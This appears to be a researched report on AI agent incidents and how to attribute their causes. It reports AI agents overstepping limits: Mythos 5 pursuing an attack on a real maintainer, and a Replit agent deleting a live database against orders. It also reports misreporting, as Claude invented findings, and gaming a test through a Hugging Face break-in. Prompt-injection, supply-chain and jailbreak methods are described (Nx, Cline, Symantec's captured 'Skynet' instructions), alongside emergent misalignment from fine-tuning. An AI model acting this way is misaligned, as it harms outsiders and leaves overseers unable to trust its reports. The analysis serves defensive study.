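In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether Mythos 5 had gone ahead because it did not know that the maintainer was a real person. During long tasks, agents summarise their own work when the full record no longer fits in the model's memory. The researchers took one such summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information. Some suggested, and others stated outright, that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the agent was on the real internet.

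The researchers then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A second program, with no internet access, generated realistic responses to the model's actions so that nobody could be harmed. Separately, the researchers asked the model directly whether the maintainer was real and whether continuing would cause harm.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that going ahead would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it continued the attempt in every rerun, even with all 16 additions. The researchers then added a section to the summary that explicitly told it not to attack. It stopped in 22 of 25 reruns and went ahead in the other 3, so a direct prohibition worked far better than information about the victim. An operator would normally put such an instruction in the prompt, and a model might give it less weight in a summary.

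The experiment separates two causes that could not be told apart in the original incident. Correcting the model's ignorance of the maintainer's identity did not stop the misconduct, as it should have if that ignorance had been necessary. The experiment provides much less evidence about how the misconduct began, because every rerun started when the plan was already well advanced. It did not test whether Mythos 5 would have formed the plan with a correct prompt, or how much it persisted because it had already started. The team suspects that training favoured finishing the task, but it had little information about how Anthropic had trained the model and could not trace the behaviour to a particular part of that training.

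Like Mythos 5, five of the six other models in the comparison, including the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, often went ahead in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, never did. For some of the models, the gap between what they said and what they did depended on which question the researchers asked. When the researchers simply asked whether the maintainer was real, they saw a clear gap only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

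Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 new simulated exercises, each beginning with a summary of failed attempts. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs. The rate was 8% for the older Opus 4.8, 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. For OpenAI's models the rate rose, from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported this trend.

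The newer Claude models may have behaved better than Mythos 5 partly because they suspected they were being tested. They raised the possibility of an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. GPT-6 Astra's high rate, by contrast, may overstate what it would do to real people, because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that the responses it was receiving were fabricated.

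The newer models behaved worse in Anthropic's own simulations. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%, always after stating that the environment was simulated. These figures are not directly comparable with AISI's because the scenarios and measures differed. But the gap between 0.3% and about 30% for the same model is a good reason not to treat either figure as its rate of misconduct in ordinary use.

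### Was it only a factual mistake?

If people tell an agent that it is in a simulation and it then harms someone real, the natural conclusion is that the agent made a factual mistake and the people are to blame. Shah and colleagues would class such unknowing harm as a mistake rather than misalignment. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar said that Anthropic's disclosure was another version of the problem at Hugging Face. He had called that problem "more of a containment story than an attacker story".

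This view has some merit. Anthropic gave its models false information, and the exercises did contain fictional companies. The research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real before it reached the wrong answer. When Anthropic inserted a statement that the target was real into that model's reasoning, the model backed away in every rerun, so its beliefs evidently affected what it did.

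That defence does not apply to Opus 4.7, which recognised that it was dealing with a real company. Its mistake concerned permission. In reruns of key moments, its reasoning questioned who owned the system or whether it had authorisation only 1.5% of the time. When Anthropic asked who had authorised the intrusion and whether the authorisation covered a real company's live system, the model acknowledged every time that it had no permission.

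The defence is also weak for Mythos 5, because its errors all favoured carrying on. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 clearly invalid arguments that models gave about the maintainer. For example, Mythos 5 found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project and concluded that the maintainer must be an AI agent, although human programmers routinely use such assistants. All 15 arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas honest confusion would probably have produced some errors in the other direction. Mythos 5 also made more of these errors than less capable Claude models, so lack of ability is a poor explanation.

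Even if Mythos 5 sincerely believed it was in a simulation, that would not excuse its failure to check. When Anthropic interrupted a replay and asked the model how likely it was that its target was real, it answered 5%. When asked why it was continuing despite that risk, it lowered its estimate to 1% or 2% and went on. It never systematically tested whether it was in a simulation, even though its plan led it to search for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which is unlikely to be part of an exercise.

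It remains uncertain whether Mythos 5 internally represented the environment as real or simulated. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. For 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 had described the environment as simulated, this text contained signs that it was real. But the tool can produce false content, and Anthropic treats this evidence as weak. The AISI replay is more useful here because it does not depend on interpreting the model's internal activity. Whatever its initial assessment of the environment, Mythos 5 carried on after receiving the correct information.

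The record should therefore include both the false information given to the models and their failure to act on evidence against it. These problems need different fixes: Anthropic would have to correct its prompts and isolate its exercises for the first, and change how its models behave for the second. Accepting a model's account of its own mistake can also weaken monitoring for later mistakes. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads models' reasoning after a run and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it concluded from the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues accordingly advise testers to count misconduct as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says its environment is not real.

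## Hijacked and tampered AI systems that do more, or less, than the attacker wanted

In the security tests at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, nobody who instructed the agents wanted to harm an outsider. An attacker who takes control of an agent does want to cause harm, so "attack" seems the obvious label, though it may not cover every cause. Attackers often need someone else's mistake to get in, and the agent may then refuse, fail or, at least in principle, cause harm that the attacker never sought.

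### How an agent comes to work for an attacker

Prompt injection exploits the way a language model receives its input. The software around the model passes it the owner's instructions, the user's request and any material needed for the task, such as an email or a web page, all as text. Labels can mark the source of each part, but how reliably the model follows them depends on its training. A sentence in an email that reads like an instruction may therefore lead the model to request an action. The software carries out this request like any other, using the owner's accounts, so the attacker does not have to break into them.

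The result of an attack depends on the attacker's instruction, the permissions the owner gave the agent and the choices the model makes. Permissions matter even when the model is easy to fool. In its security bulletin *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), Amazon Web Services acknowledged that two of its AI coding tools were open to prompt injection from malicious files. The tools could run some commands without asking the user to confirm them, and invisible characters sometimes disguised the commands. A request for confirmation would give a person the chance to stop a malicious command, though it would not make the model better at recognising a trick.

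Attackers can also alter the program that gives an agent its orders, or retrain the model itself. In the Amazon Q and Nx cases, they altered programs so that the agent would receive the instruction as though its user or maker had written it. In the Cline case, an attacker planted the instruction in something the agent read, which is prompt injection in the strict sense.

### Amazon Q: a destructive instruction that failed

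Amazon Q Developer is an AI coding assistant that AWS offers as an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. In July 2025 an intruder added an instruction to the extension for the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. According to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025), the intruder submitted a change to the extension's public code on 13 July, and the instruction went out in an official release on 17 July. By then or soon afterwards, the extension had more than 964,000 installations across all its versions.

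The intruder got in through CodeBuild, an AWS service that automatically builds and tests code. AWS (2025) explained that when CodeBuild runs a change proposed by an outsider, that change can read the build machine's memory and extract the token that gives access to the project. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) adds that the token had broader permissions than it should have. The intruder could therefore write to the project directly, and the next release automatically included the malicious code.

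AWS found that a syntax error had prevented the code from working, and said the code had changed nothing in any customer's systems. *CodeBreach*, by the cloud security company Wiz, says the code ran on users' machines before failing because of a typo. The two accounts may describe the same failure, and neither mentions deleted files.

404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* first reported that the intruder said they wanted to expose Amazon's AI "security theater". The intruder also said they had made the wiper defective on purpose, as a warning. If that is true, the harmless outcome was intended; otherwise, a typing mistake protected the extension's users. AWS's finding is compatible with both explanations, because a deliberate error and a careless one can look identical in code.

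The case provides little evidence about the model's choices, because the code apparently failed before the assistant could act on the instruction. It provides clearer evidence about the defect in CodeBuild. AWS addressed the tampered extension and the CodeBuild weakness in separate bulletins. It replaced the stolen credentials after the tampering and added protection against memory dumps to fix the weakness. If AWS had recorded only an attack on the extension, its other customers might not have learned that their own projects were exposed.

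### Nx: malware that asked the victims' AI tools for help

A month later, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software, on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity* gives the Nx team's account. An automated check on proposed code changes inserted each change's title into a command without removing anything dangerous. The check ran with the project's own permissions, including write access that it did not need but had because of an outdated default setting. An attacker wrote a title containing commands, which gave them a token that could alter the project. They used it to steal another token, which could publish packages. The malicious versions remained available for four hours.

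The attackers wanted passwords, access tokens and cryptocurrency wallets. Ordinary code in the packages collected tokens and settings from each computer. It also looked for three AI coding tools, Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, and told any it found to list other files worth stealing. It started the tools with options that turn off their requests for confirmation, a safeguard the owner may have left on. It then uploaded the stolen data to public repositories in the victims' own GitHub accounts, where anyone could copy it.

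The AI tools contributed little to the attack. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* examines leaked data from more than a thousand of the roughly 1,700 users whose secrets became public. About half of the victims had at least one of the AI tools. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. Gemini refused less often, but its default limits on which folders it could open blocked almost a quarter of its runs. Many other runs searched only Nx's own folder and returned the same 14 or 15 harmless files. Some never started because the user had run out of credit or because Claude required approval before turning off its confirmation requests.

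The AI tools stole data in fewer than a quarter of cases. Wiz found under 100 valid secrets in the 20,000 files the tools helped to steal, compared with more than 2,000 secrets leaked in the whole incident. It saw no successful theft of cryptocurrency data. By the removal test, the tools slightly increased the harm, most of which would have happened without them.

Slow repairs probably did more damage. Almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than a day after GitHub took down the public pages. The attackers used such tokens to publish over 6,700 private code repositories from at least 480 accounts.

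The attackers rewrote their instruction to the AI tools several times within about two hours. In *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack*, McCarty (2025) ran four versions on his own Mac to see what the tools would do.

| What the instruction asked for | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Wallets and keys, by name | Worked every time; 37,810 files | Refused every time |
| Text files, supposedly for an authorised security test | Nothing on the first run; about 408,000 files on the second | 181,071 files |
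| Settings and other text files, as a routine search | Failed every time | Worked in 2 of 10 runs; 587 files in one successful run |
| Settings files on a Linux computer | No files found | 89 files |

Claude's refusals of the first version were the model's choice, while most of Gemini's failures came from limits on what the tool could open. The attackers' own wording also reduced what they collected. The last version described a Linux computer, so Claude did not search several folders that exist only on a Mac. In two of five repeat runs, Gemini created the file the attackers wanted and then reported that it could not create it.

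McCarty's results conflict with Wiz's on one point. Wiz found that presenting the request as a security test led to refusals in the real attack, whereas in McCarty's test Claude refused the original request and complied with the disguised one. McCarty tested a single computer and ran some versions only a few times, so Wiz's data are better evidence of what happened in the attack. Both found behaviour too erratic for an attacker to rely on, so an owner cannot count on a refusal either.

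### Cline: an agent that did as it was told

Cline is an open-source AI coding assistant with more than five million installations. On 21 December 2025 its maintainers set up a Claude-based agent to sort the issues (bug reports and requests) that users file on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by filing an issue. The agent could run commands, and its instructions automatically included the issue's title.

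The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed the danger. Writing as adnanthekhan (2026), in *Clinejection*, he described how an issue title could lead to the theft of Cline's publishing credentials:

1. The title tells the agent to install a software package before it starts work. The package contains a script that runs on installation, so the model has no opportunity to inspect what the script does.
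2. The script fills the project's cache, a store of reusable files, with more than 10 gigabytes of junk. GitHub then deletes the older, legitimate files, and the script puts altered ones in their place.
3. The program that publishes Cline's nightly test version loads the altered files, which steal its publishing tokens. These tokens can also publish the normal version.

The maintainers had limited the agent's access to the project, and it had no permission to publish anything. The shared cache made these limits much less useful. In Khan's tests on a copy of the project, Claude installed the package every time.

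Someone else exploited the problem before Cline fixed it. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, found that on 27 January an unknown person had filed an issue with a title copied from Khan's tests. Khan had run those tests in a public copy of the project, and Bargury concluded that the intruder had probably found the method there. On 17 February somebody used a stolen token to publish a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent.

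According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), this version was available for about eight hours and contained no malicious code. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relayed an estimate of about 4,000 downloads, though the number of affected machines may differ. Cline called the addition benign, which is generous because OpenClaw can have full access to the computer it runs on and users had not agreed to install it.

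The intruder's aim is uncertain. Bargury thought the episode was probably a bug hunter's demonstration, because the added software was legitimate and the same account had just targeted a repository that another company, New Relic, had set up for bug hunters. The agent's role is also inferred. Khan considered the agent the most obvious way in but could not confirm that the intruder had used it, and Bargury later recovered the deleted issue from an archive. If they are right, the agent followed the instruction in the issue's title without refusing or doing anything on its own initiative.

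Cline made much the same mistake as Nx had six months earlier. Both projects let a title written by an outsider reach something that could execute commands. At Nx the title went straight into a command, whereas at Cline it went through a model that could have refused to act on it but did not in Khan's tests.

The maintainers had time to prevent the harm. Khan reported the problem on 1 January and tried to reach them three more times, but they acted only when he published his findings on 9 February. They then removed the agent within half an hour, but deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The next day an anonymous person told Khan that stolen credentials still worked. When Khan passed this on, Cline replied that it had revoked them all. If the maintainers had acted on the January report within three weeks, they would have stopped the theft by this route. If they had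 deleted the right token in February, the stolen one would have been useless.

### Tampering with the model itself

The attackers in these three cases did not modify the AI models. An attacker who retrains a model might also change its behaviour in ways that nobody intended. The evidence comes from experiments on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations.

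Betley and colleagues first demonstrated the effect in 2025. They fine-tuned several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained the models further on a smaller set of examples. The examples contained code with security flaws, although the requests in them did not ask for flawed code. Afterwards, some of GPT-4o's answers to unrelated questions expressed a willingness to kill people or a wish to take over the world.

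*Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes two main controls. Betley and colleagues trained some models on secure code and others on insecure code presented as teaching material. Neither group showed the same broad misbehaviour, so flawed code was not enough by itself to cause it. The apparent purpose of the examples seems to have mattered too.

How often the effect appeared depended heavily on the questions asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the best-known figure for GPT-4o of about 20% misaligned answers came from eight questions that the original team picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a rate of about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

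Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then asked both to complete 240 neutral sentences. One sentence began with someone betraying the speaker's trust. The secure-code copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that the speaker ended the friendship, while the insecure-code copy described the speaker hunting the person down with a gun.

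GPT-4o again became more misaligned on every measure. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B did so in both of two training runs with different random starting points. Three others did so in one run. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B each have more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so size may matter. But two models are little evidence for a threshold, and the larger and more capable models now in use may respond differently.

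Other training material can have a stronger effect. All 12 models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on reckless medical advice became more misaligned, although some of the test sentences concerned safety and so overlapped with the training. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%.

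Researchers disagree about why such narrow training has broad effects. One explanation, which *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) attributes to Soligo and colleagues, is that models learn a broad solution more easily than a narrow one. A model that is harmful to users in general would produce all the flawed code in its training data, and this may be simpler to learn than being harmful only when writing code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the question as open.

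Suppose an attacker secretly retrains a company's coding model to add a weakness to the software it writes. If emergent misalignment follows, the model might also deceive staff or misuse private data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* notes that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy. The attacker would have caused this behaviour without aiming for it, and probably wouldn't want it, since a model that threatens its users is likely to attract an investigation. The incident would combine an attack with autonomous misbehaviour, so removing the planted weakness from the company's software would repair only part of the damage.

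A careful attacker might avoid the side effect by stopping training early. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. In five of the seven training runs that produced broad misalignment, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. They recommend early stopping as a precaution for legitimate developers, but the skill in their experiment was writing insecure code, which this attacker would want to keep.

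Attackers would also have reason to hide a few bad examples among many ordinary ones, whereas the original experiments used only bad ones. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites an argument by Minder and colleagues that data as narrow as this are an unrealistic stand-in for full training. Adding harmless examples makes misalignment less visible but may not remove it. *Knowingly Wrong* and *Conditional misalignment* (2026) both report that models trained on such mixtures can pass general tests but still misbehave when a prompt resembles the training material. A company that checked a tampered model with ordinary questions might therefore miss the misalignment.

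These experiments make it plausible that tampering has unintended side effects, particularly in large models. They are weaker evidence about what a real attack would do, because they mostly measured models' written answers to questions. A model that writes about violence or deception will not necessarily act violently or deceptively when it has access to email and company files.

### Has a hijacked agent gone further than its attacker wanted?

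None of the three supply-chain cases contains a clear example. The closest is in McCarty's tests, where the second instruction asked for plain-text files in general and Claude listed several types of settings file that the instruction had not named. Claude was filling in the details of a vague instruction rather than exceeding it. Attacks can cause harm beyond the attacker's aim without AI, as happened with two pieces of self-spreading malware, the Morris worm and NotPetya.

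To establish that an agent did more than the attacker wanted, an investigator needs to know the attacker's instructions, the agent's actions and the attacker's aim. The Nx case comes closest to this, because the packages preserved the instructions and many of the results became public. In the Amazon Q case, the evidence of the attacker's aim comes from the attacker. In the Cline case, Bargury recovered the issue title but not the script it led the agent to run.

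Such cases may be hard to find in incident records. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attacks seen in real use from safety failures that no adversary triggered. A case where an agent followed an attacker's order and then did something worse would be classed as an attack, along with cases where the agent did only what the attacker asked. There may also be few such cases, since only 10 of the 72 real-world harms examined in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) involved an attacker.

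The expectation that agents will exceed an attacker's orders is therefore inferred from how they behave under legitimate ones. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to pass a test, and Mythos 5 put pressure on a real software maintainer although nobody had told it to. A model with such tendencies would probably keep them if its instructions came from a criminal. But those agents had hard goals and hours or days to pursue them, whereas the attackers at Nx and Cline wanted a list of files and a package installed. An agent has much more room for initiative when an attacker hands it a whole operation than when it is given a short, specific job.

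## Attackers who hand their operations to AI agents

When an attacker hands a whole operation to an AI agent, the hostile intent comes from a person, but the agent makes many of the decisions. The public evidence rarely includes both the attacker's instructions and a record of what the agent did, so it is often hard to tell which harmful acts the attacker ordered and which the agent added.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

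In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

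Human operators chose the targets and built a program that split each intrusion into small tasks and passed them to copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The operators lied to Claude, saying that they worked for real security firms and that it was helping with defensive testing. Anthropic's own testers had also given Claude false information about its targets, but by mistake.

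Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In a shorter summary, Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. People approved the move from reconnaissance to breaking in, the use of stolen credentials to reach further systems, and the final choice of data to take.

The operators had less control than these approvals suggest. In one example from the full report, Claude spent two to six hours using stolen credentials to enter a database, extracting password data, creating a hidden account for later access and downloading the results. A person then spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the findings and approving what to take. The report is also inconsistent about when the use of stolen credentials needed approval. In one passage, people authorise their use to move through a network, while in another, human approval is limited to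 particularly sensitive systems. Claude may therefore have chosen many of its routes without approval.

Even so, nothing Anthropic describes shows Claude going beyond what the operators wanted. They were seeking intelligence, and Claude worked out how to get it. The hidden account was also useful to them, since Anthropic found signs that they later passed their access to other teams.

Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made them up, reporting credentials that did not work or presenting public information as a critical discovery. The operators had to check its results, which made the campaign less effective.

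### Doubts about Anthropic's evidence

Murray (2025) criticised the report in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* for leaving out indicators of compromise. These traces, such as the attackers' tools and network addresses, let other organisations check whether the same group has broken into their systems. The security expert Kevin Beaumont made the same complaint, according to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, and the researcher Daniel Card called the report "a marketing stunt". The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes the AI scientist Yann LeCun, who accused the company of using "dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence.

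The missing indicators were a serious omission for possible victims, but publishing them would not have settled how much the AI did, because a network address is little help in working out who or what chose each command. The best evidence would be the record of what the operators asked and how Claude responded, which Anthropic summarised but did not publish. Anthropic based its estimate of the AI's share on the pace, number and pattern of requests, and did not explain how it divided the work into percentages. It also saw only the group's use of Claude, so it could have missed decisions that people made elsewhere.

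The speed of the requests is weaker evidence than Anthropic suggested. A day after publication, the company corrected its summary from "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second. A person could not type that fast, but an ordinary script could send requests at that rate, so the speed shows that the operation was automated but not that an AI was making the choices.

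Later cases make it clear that attackers delegate much of their work to AI agents, although nobody outside Anthropic can check the figure of 80% to 90%. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) found that every class of attacker the company had investigated, from state services to lone individuals, worked this way. In one case linked to the criminal collective ShinyHunters, someone stole more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 corporate accounts, in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. The security company Sophos (2026) describes agents in its own cases that reduced weeks of manual trial and error to days, although the techniques were familiar.

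### The breach notified in Spain

*Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque*, published by Spain's data protection agency (AEPD) on 14 September 2026, describes the first personal data breach reported to the agency in which an attacker appears to have used an AI agent. The AI agent looked for vulnerabilities in generic files and logged in. It then searched the application for flaws on its own and found one that let it open invoices and change personal data.

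The agency's account comes from the organisation that suffered the breach, and the agency had not yet analysed it. The agency named neither the organisation nor the model, but said that a third party had apparently used the agent to link the stages of the attack. On this account, a human decided to attack and the agent chose at least some of the steps. The flaw in the application also contributed, so the incident probably combined an attack with an accident.

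If the agent did anything the attacker did not order, it was most likely changing personal data. An attacker who only wanted invoices would have had no obvious reason to alter people's records, though one preparing a fraud might. The agency's wording also leaves unclear whether the agent changed any data or only gained the ability to. Parker (2026) notes in *AI That Acts Alone Doesn’t Decide Alone* that full details of the agent's instructions, its permissions and how closely anyone supervised it are not public. Nobody can therefore tell from the public record whether the agent exceeded its instructions.

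### Symantec's captured instructions

The security company Symantec obtained an AI agent's instructions but saw none of its actions. In the summer of 2026, its researchers ran a honeypot, a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that an attack tool mistook the decoy for a working model and sent it a complete set of instructions.

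The tool searches the internet for AI models that their owners have left exposed and uses them to plan attacks on others. The attacker's agent runs its reasoning on a stranger's model at the stranger's expense, which also helps the attacker stay anonymous and avoid being banned by an AI company. The model's owner contributes to the attack by accident, often by keeping default settings that leave the server open.

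The operators ordered the model to find targets, break into them, steal databases and credentials, and install software that mines cryptocurrency. The model could take up to 100,000 steps and had about 74 tools. In a directive called "Skynet", the operators told it to use the tools without asking permission. They evidently expected some models to refuse. They described reading secret keys as ordinary development work, cast the model as a fictional companion for whom refusing would be a betrayal, and banned words such as "illegal" from its code replies.

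The human operators therefore chose the kinds of harm and left the agent to choose the victims and most of the methods. They delegated much more than the operators of the 2025 espionage campaign, who named each target. However, the honeypot did not execute the attackers' tools (Poireault, 2026, *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*), so the capture shows what the operators were willing to delegate but not whether a real model would have obeyed, failed or done something worse.

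### Delegation, error and escalation

An agent's harmful act in such an operation can stand in one of three relations to what the attacker wanted.

| Relation | What the agent does | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Picks the means to the attacker's end | An order or approval broad enough to cover the act |
| Error | Attempts what the attacker asked, but fails or hits the wrong target | A plan that matches the order and a result that does not |
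| Escalation | Takes up an aim or a level of harm that nobody chose | A narrower order, a record of the agent choosing the further act, and no approval from the attacker |

Suppose an attacker tells an agent to copy one company's customer list without disrupting its business. If the agent guesses a password to get in, that is delegation. If it copies the list of another company with a similar name, that is an error. If it encrypts the target company's servers and demands a ransom, that is escalation. Only escalation adds autonomous misbehaviour to the attack. An error adds an accident if it causes harm, though Claude's errors in the espionage campaign mostly hindered the attackers.

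Broad orders make escalation harder to identify. The operators in Symantec's case accepted almost any exposed machine as a target, so an agent that installed mining software on a hospital's server would still be doing what they asked. Wiping the hospital's records would go beyond the reported orders, which didn't call for destruction. An attacker who tells an agent to use any means necessary has accepted even destruction in advance. The attacker is then responsible for the result, but the model's developer would still want to know that the model chose the most destructive option available.

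An investigator also needs to know when the attacker learned of each act. If an attacker discovers that the agent has broken into a second company and tells it to continue, that break-in was escalation and whatever follows is delegation. A single label for the whole operation would hide this change.

Error and escalation can look identical from outside, since in both cases the agent has harmed someone the attacker did not name. The agent's own explanation is poor evidence, as Mythos 5's reasoning about its supposedly simulated targets showed. A better test is to replay the operation safely from a saved record, as AISI did, and correct the agent's mistake. An agent that stops when told it has the wrong company probably made an error, while a factual mistake alone does not explain why an agent would continue. But the test requires the original model and a detailed record, and an attacker is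 unlikely to provide either.

### Is there a documented case of escalation?

Neither the espionage campaign nor the Spanish breach provides a clear example, and Symantec saw no actions. Anthropic's 2026 report describes some striking autonomy, but its clearest example is one of delegation. A group whose activity was consistent with Russian state espionage used agents that, as designed, monitored whether security products had detected its malware and rewrote any detected malware until it went undetected. Across the cases in that report, people still set the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

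Research has tended to treat agents that attackers exploit separately from agents that themselves become the threat. Irregular's *Emergent cyber behavior when AI agents become offensive threat actors* makes this distinction and studies only the second kind. An agent that escalates during a criminal's operation would fit both categories.

The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that escalation is rare. Victims seldom see the attacker's instructions, and criminals have little reason to report that their agent went too far. AI companies can see the instructions and the agent's actions, but only on their own services, and Anthropic publishes a selection of its most notable cases. Attackers who run models on their own or stolen machines may leave no record of either for these companies to see. But an attacker who approves each major step, as the 2025 group did, gives an agent fewer chances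 to pursue something else. Escalation after misuse is plausible, given how agents have behaved in tests, but it is still a prediction.

### Does the difference matter during an attack?

Who or what is behind an intrusion hardly matters for the first technical steps of the response. The security vendor Cynet argues in its *1H 2026 Examination of Cyber Hostility and Operations* (2026) that for a defender, whether an intruder is an attacker, an autonomous agent or a test is "almost beside the point", because the way in exists regardless. Hugging Face's clean-up supports this, since the company closed the right weaknesses even though it wrongly assumed that an outside attacker ran the agents.

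Defenders may also not have time to establish whether the attacker or the agent chose each action, and a team that waited to do so would probably lose more data. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, an attacker went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. *Spain logs its first data breach by an AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) reports the Spanish agency's warning that organisations which planned their responses around human intruders may not keep up with an agent probing many systems at once.

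The difference matters more once responders try to influence the attacker. A victim who negotiates assumes that the extortionist knows what the agent has taken and can make it stop, but neither is certain. Claude falsely reported successes to the espionage group, so an extortionist relying on an agent could sincerely claim to hold data that does not exist. A victim could ask for a sample of the data and for a pause in the intrusion. A pause would be some evidence that the extortionist controls the agent, though the intrusion might resume later.

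Deterrence has a similar weakness. TechRadar's *When the attacker has no human left to catch* concerns an intrusion that an agent carried out from start to finish. When someone misuses an agent, there is still a person to catch, and the threat of arrest or sanctions may discourage that person from starting the attack or approving its next step. But an agent with permission for 100,000 steps may not return to its operator for a decision, so a threat that changes the operator's mind will not stop the agent unless the operator intervenes.

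Someone other than the attacker may be able to stop the agent. Anthropic ended the 2025 group's use of Claude by banning its accounts as it identified them, over about ten days. If the attacker is using a stolen model, the model's owner can shut off access, although a tool like the one Symantec captured could look for another exposed model. If the attacker runs the model privately, responders may have to cut off the agent's access to the victim's systems instead.

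Escalation also makes it risky to leave an intruder in place to watch it. Responders sometimes do this to learn what a spy is after, assuming the spy wants to stay unnoticed and won't damage the systems. An agent working for that spy might be less careful. If it starts deleting files or entering unrelated networks, responders can no longer predict its actions from the attacker's usual habits, and they should cut it off even if they don't yet know who sent it.

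## Incident databases and experiments that separate causes

People who compile incident databases often work from little more than a news story or a company's statement, which they have to fit into fixed fields. If a form has room for only one cause, people who later use the database cannot recover the others from it. Researchers can recover some of them through experiments, by recreating the incident and removing its causes one at a time.

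### How four schemes record the same incident

In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted the live database of a business called SaaStr. According to Wang and colleagues, the user had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission, and the agent later misreported what it had done. The incident had two causes, though nobody attacked the agent. The agent made changes that its user had forbidden, and its development work shared a database with the live site, which made an accident likely.

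MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to relabel the reports in the AI Incident Database. It classifies the harm as intentional in about half of all incidents, mostly because people use AI to deceive others. The largest group of incidents involves malicious actors, chiefly in fraud and targeted manipulation, and the most common purpose of the AI systems is making deepfake videos. The Replit deletion would presumably be labelled "unintentional", as it would be if the agent had mistyped a file name. MIT also publishes a list of possible causes for each incident, which may preserve more detail, but the model infers these from reports of uneven quality.

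The Agent Incident Registry is more specific about agents. Kumar and colleagues gathered 602 candidate records and had 487 after merging duplicates. Each record has one disclosure class, such as "in the wild" or "safety failure", and one causal role, such as "agent acted" or "AI as target", but it can have several mechanism codes, and 350 records do. A record can therefore list both a hijacked goal and abused privileges, but it cannot be classed as both an attack and a safety failure. Kumar and colleagues marked the causal role as debatable in 113 records. A second reviewer checked every label but could see the first reviewer's choices, so the registry has no measure of how often two reviewers would agree independently.

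Ezell and colleagues instead treat an incident as a chain of causes. Their framework separates system factors (how developers trained and built the agent), contextual factors (its task, tools and information) and cognitive errors (failures to notice, understand, decide or act properly). System and contextual factors help to produce the cognitive error, which comes closest to the harm. In the Replit case, an analyst could record the shared database, the agent's access to it and the decision to go ahead.

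Outsiders rarely have the evidence needed to fill in such a chain. Ezell and colleagues tried to do so for EchoLeak, the demonstration in which an email made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak private data. They could tell that Copilot's software had failed to filter the email, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden command for a genuine request or had recognised it as malicious and obeyed anyway. To determine that, they would need the agent's activity logs and its written reasoning.

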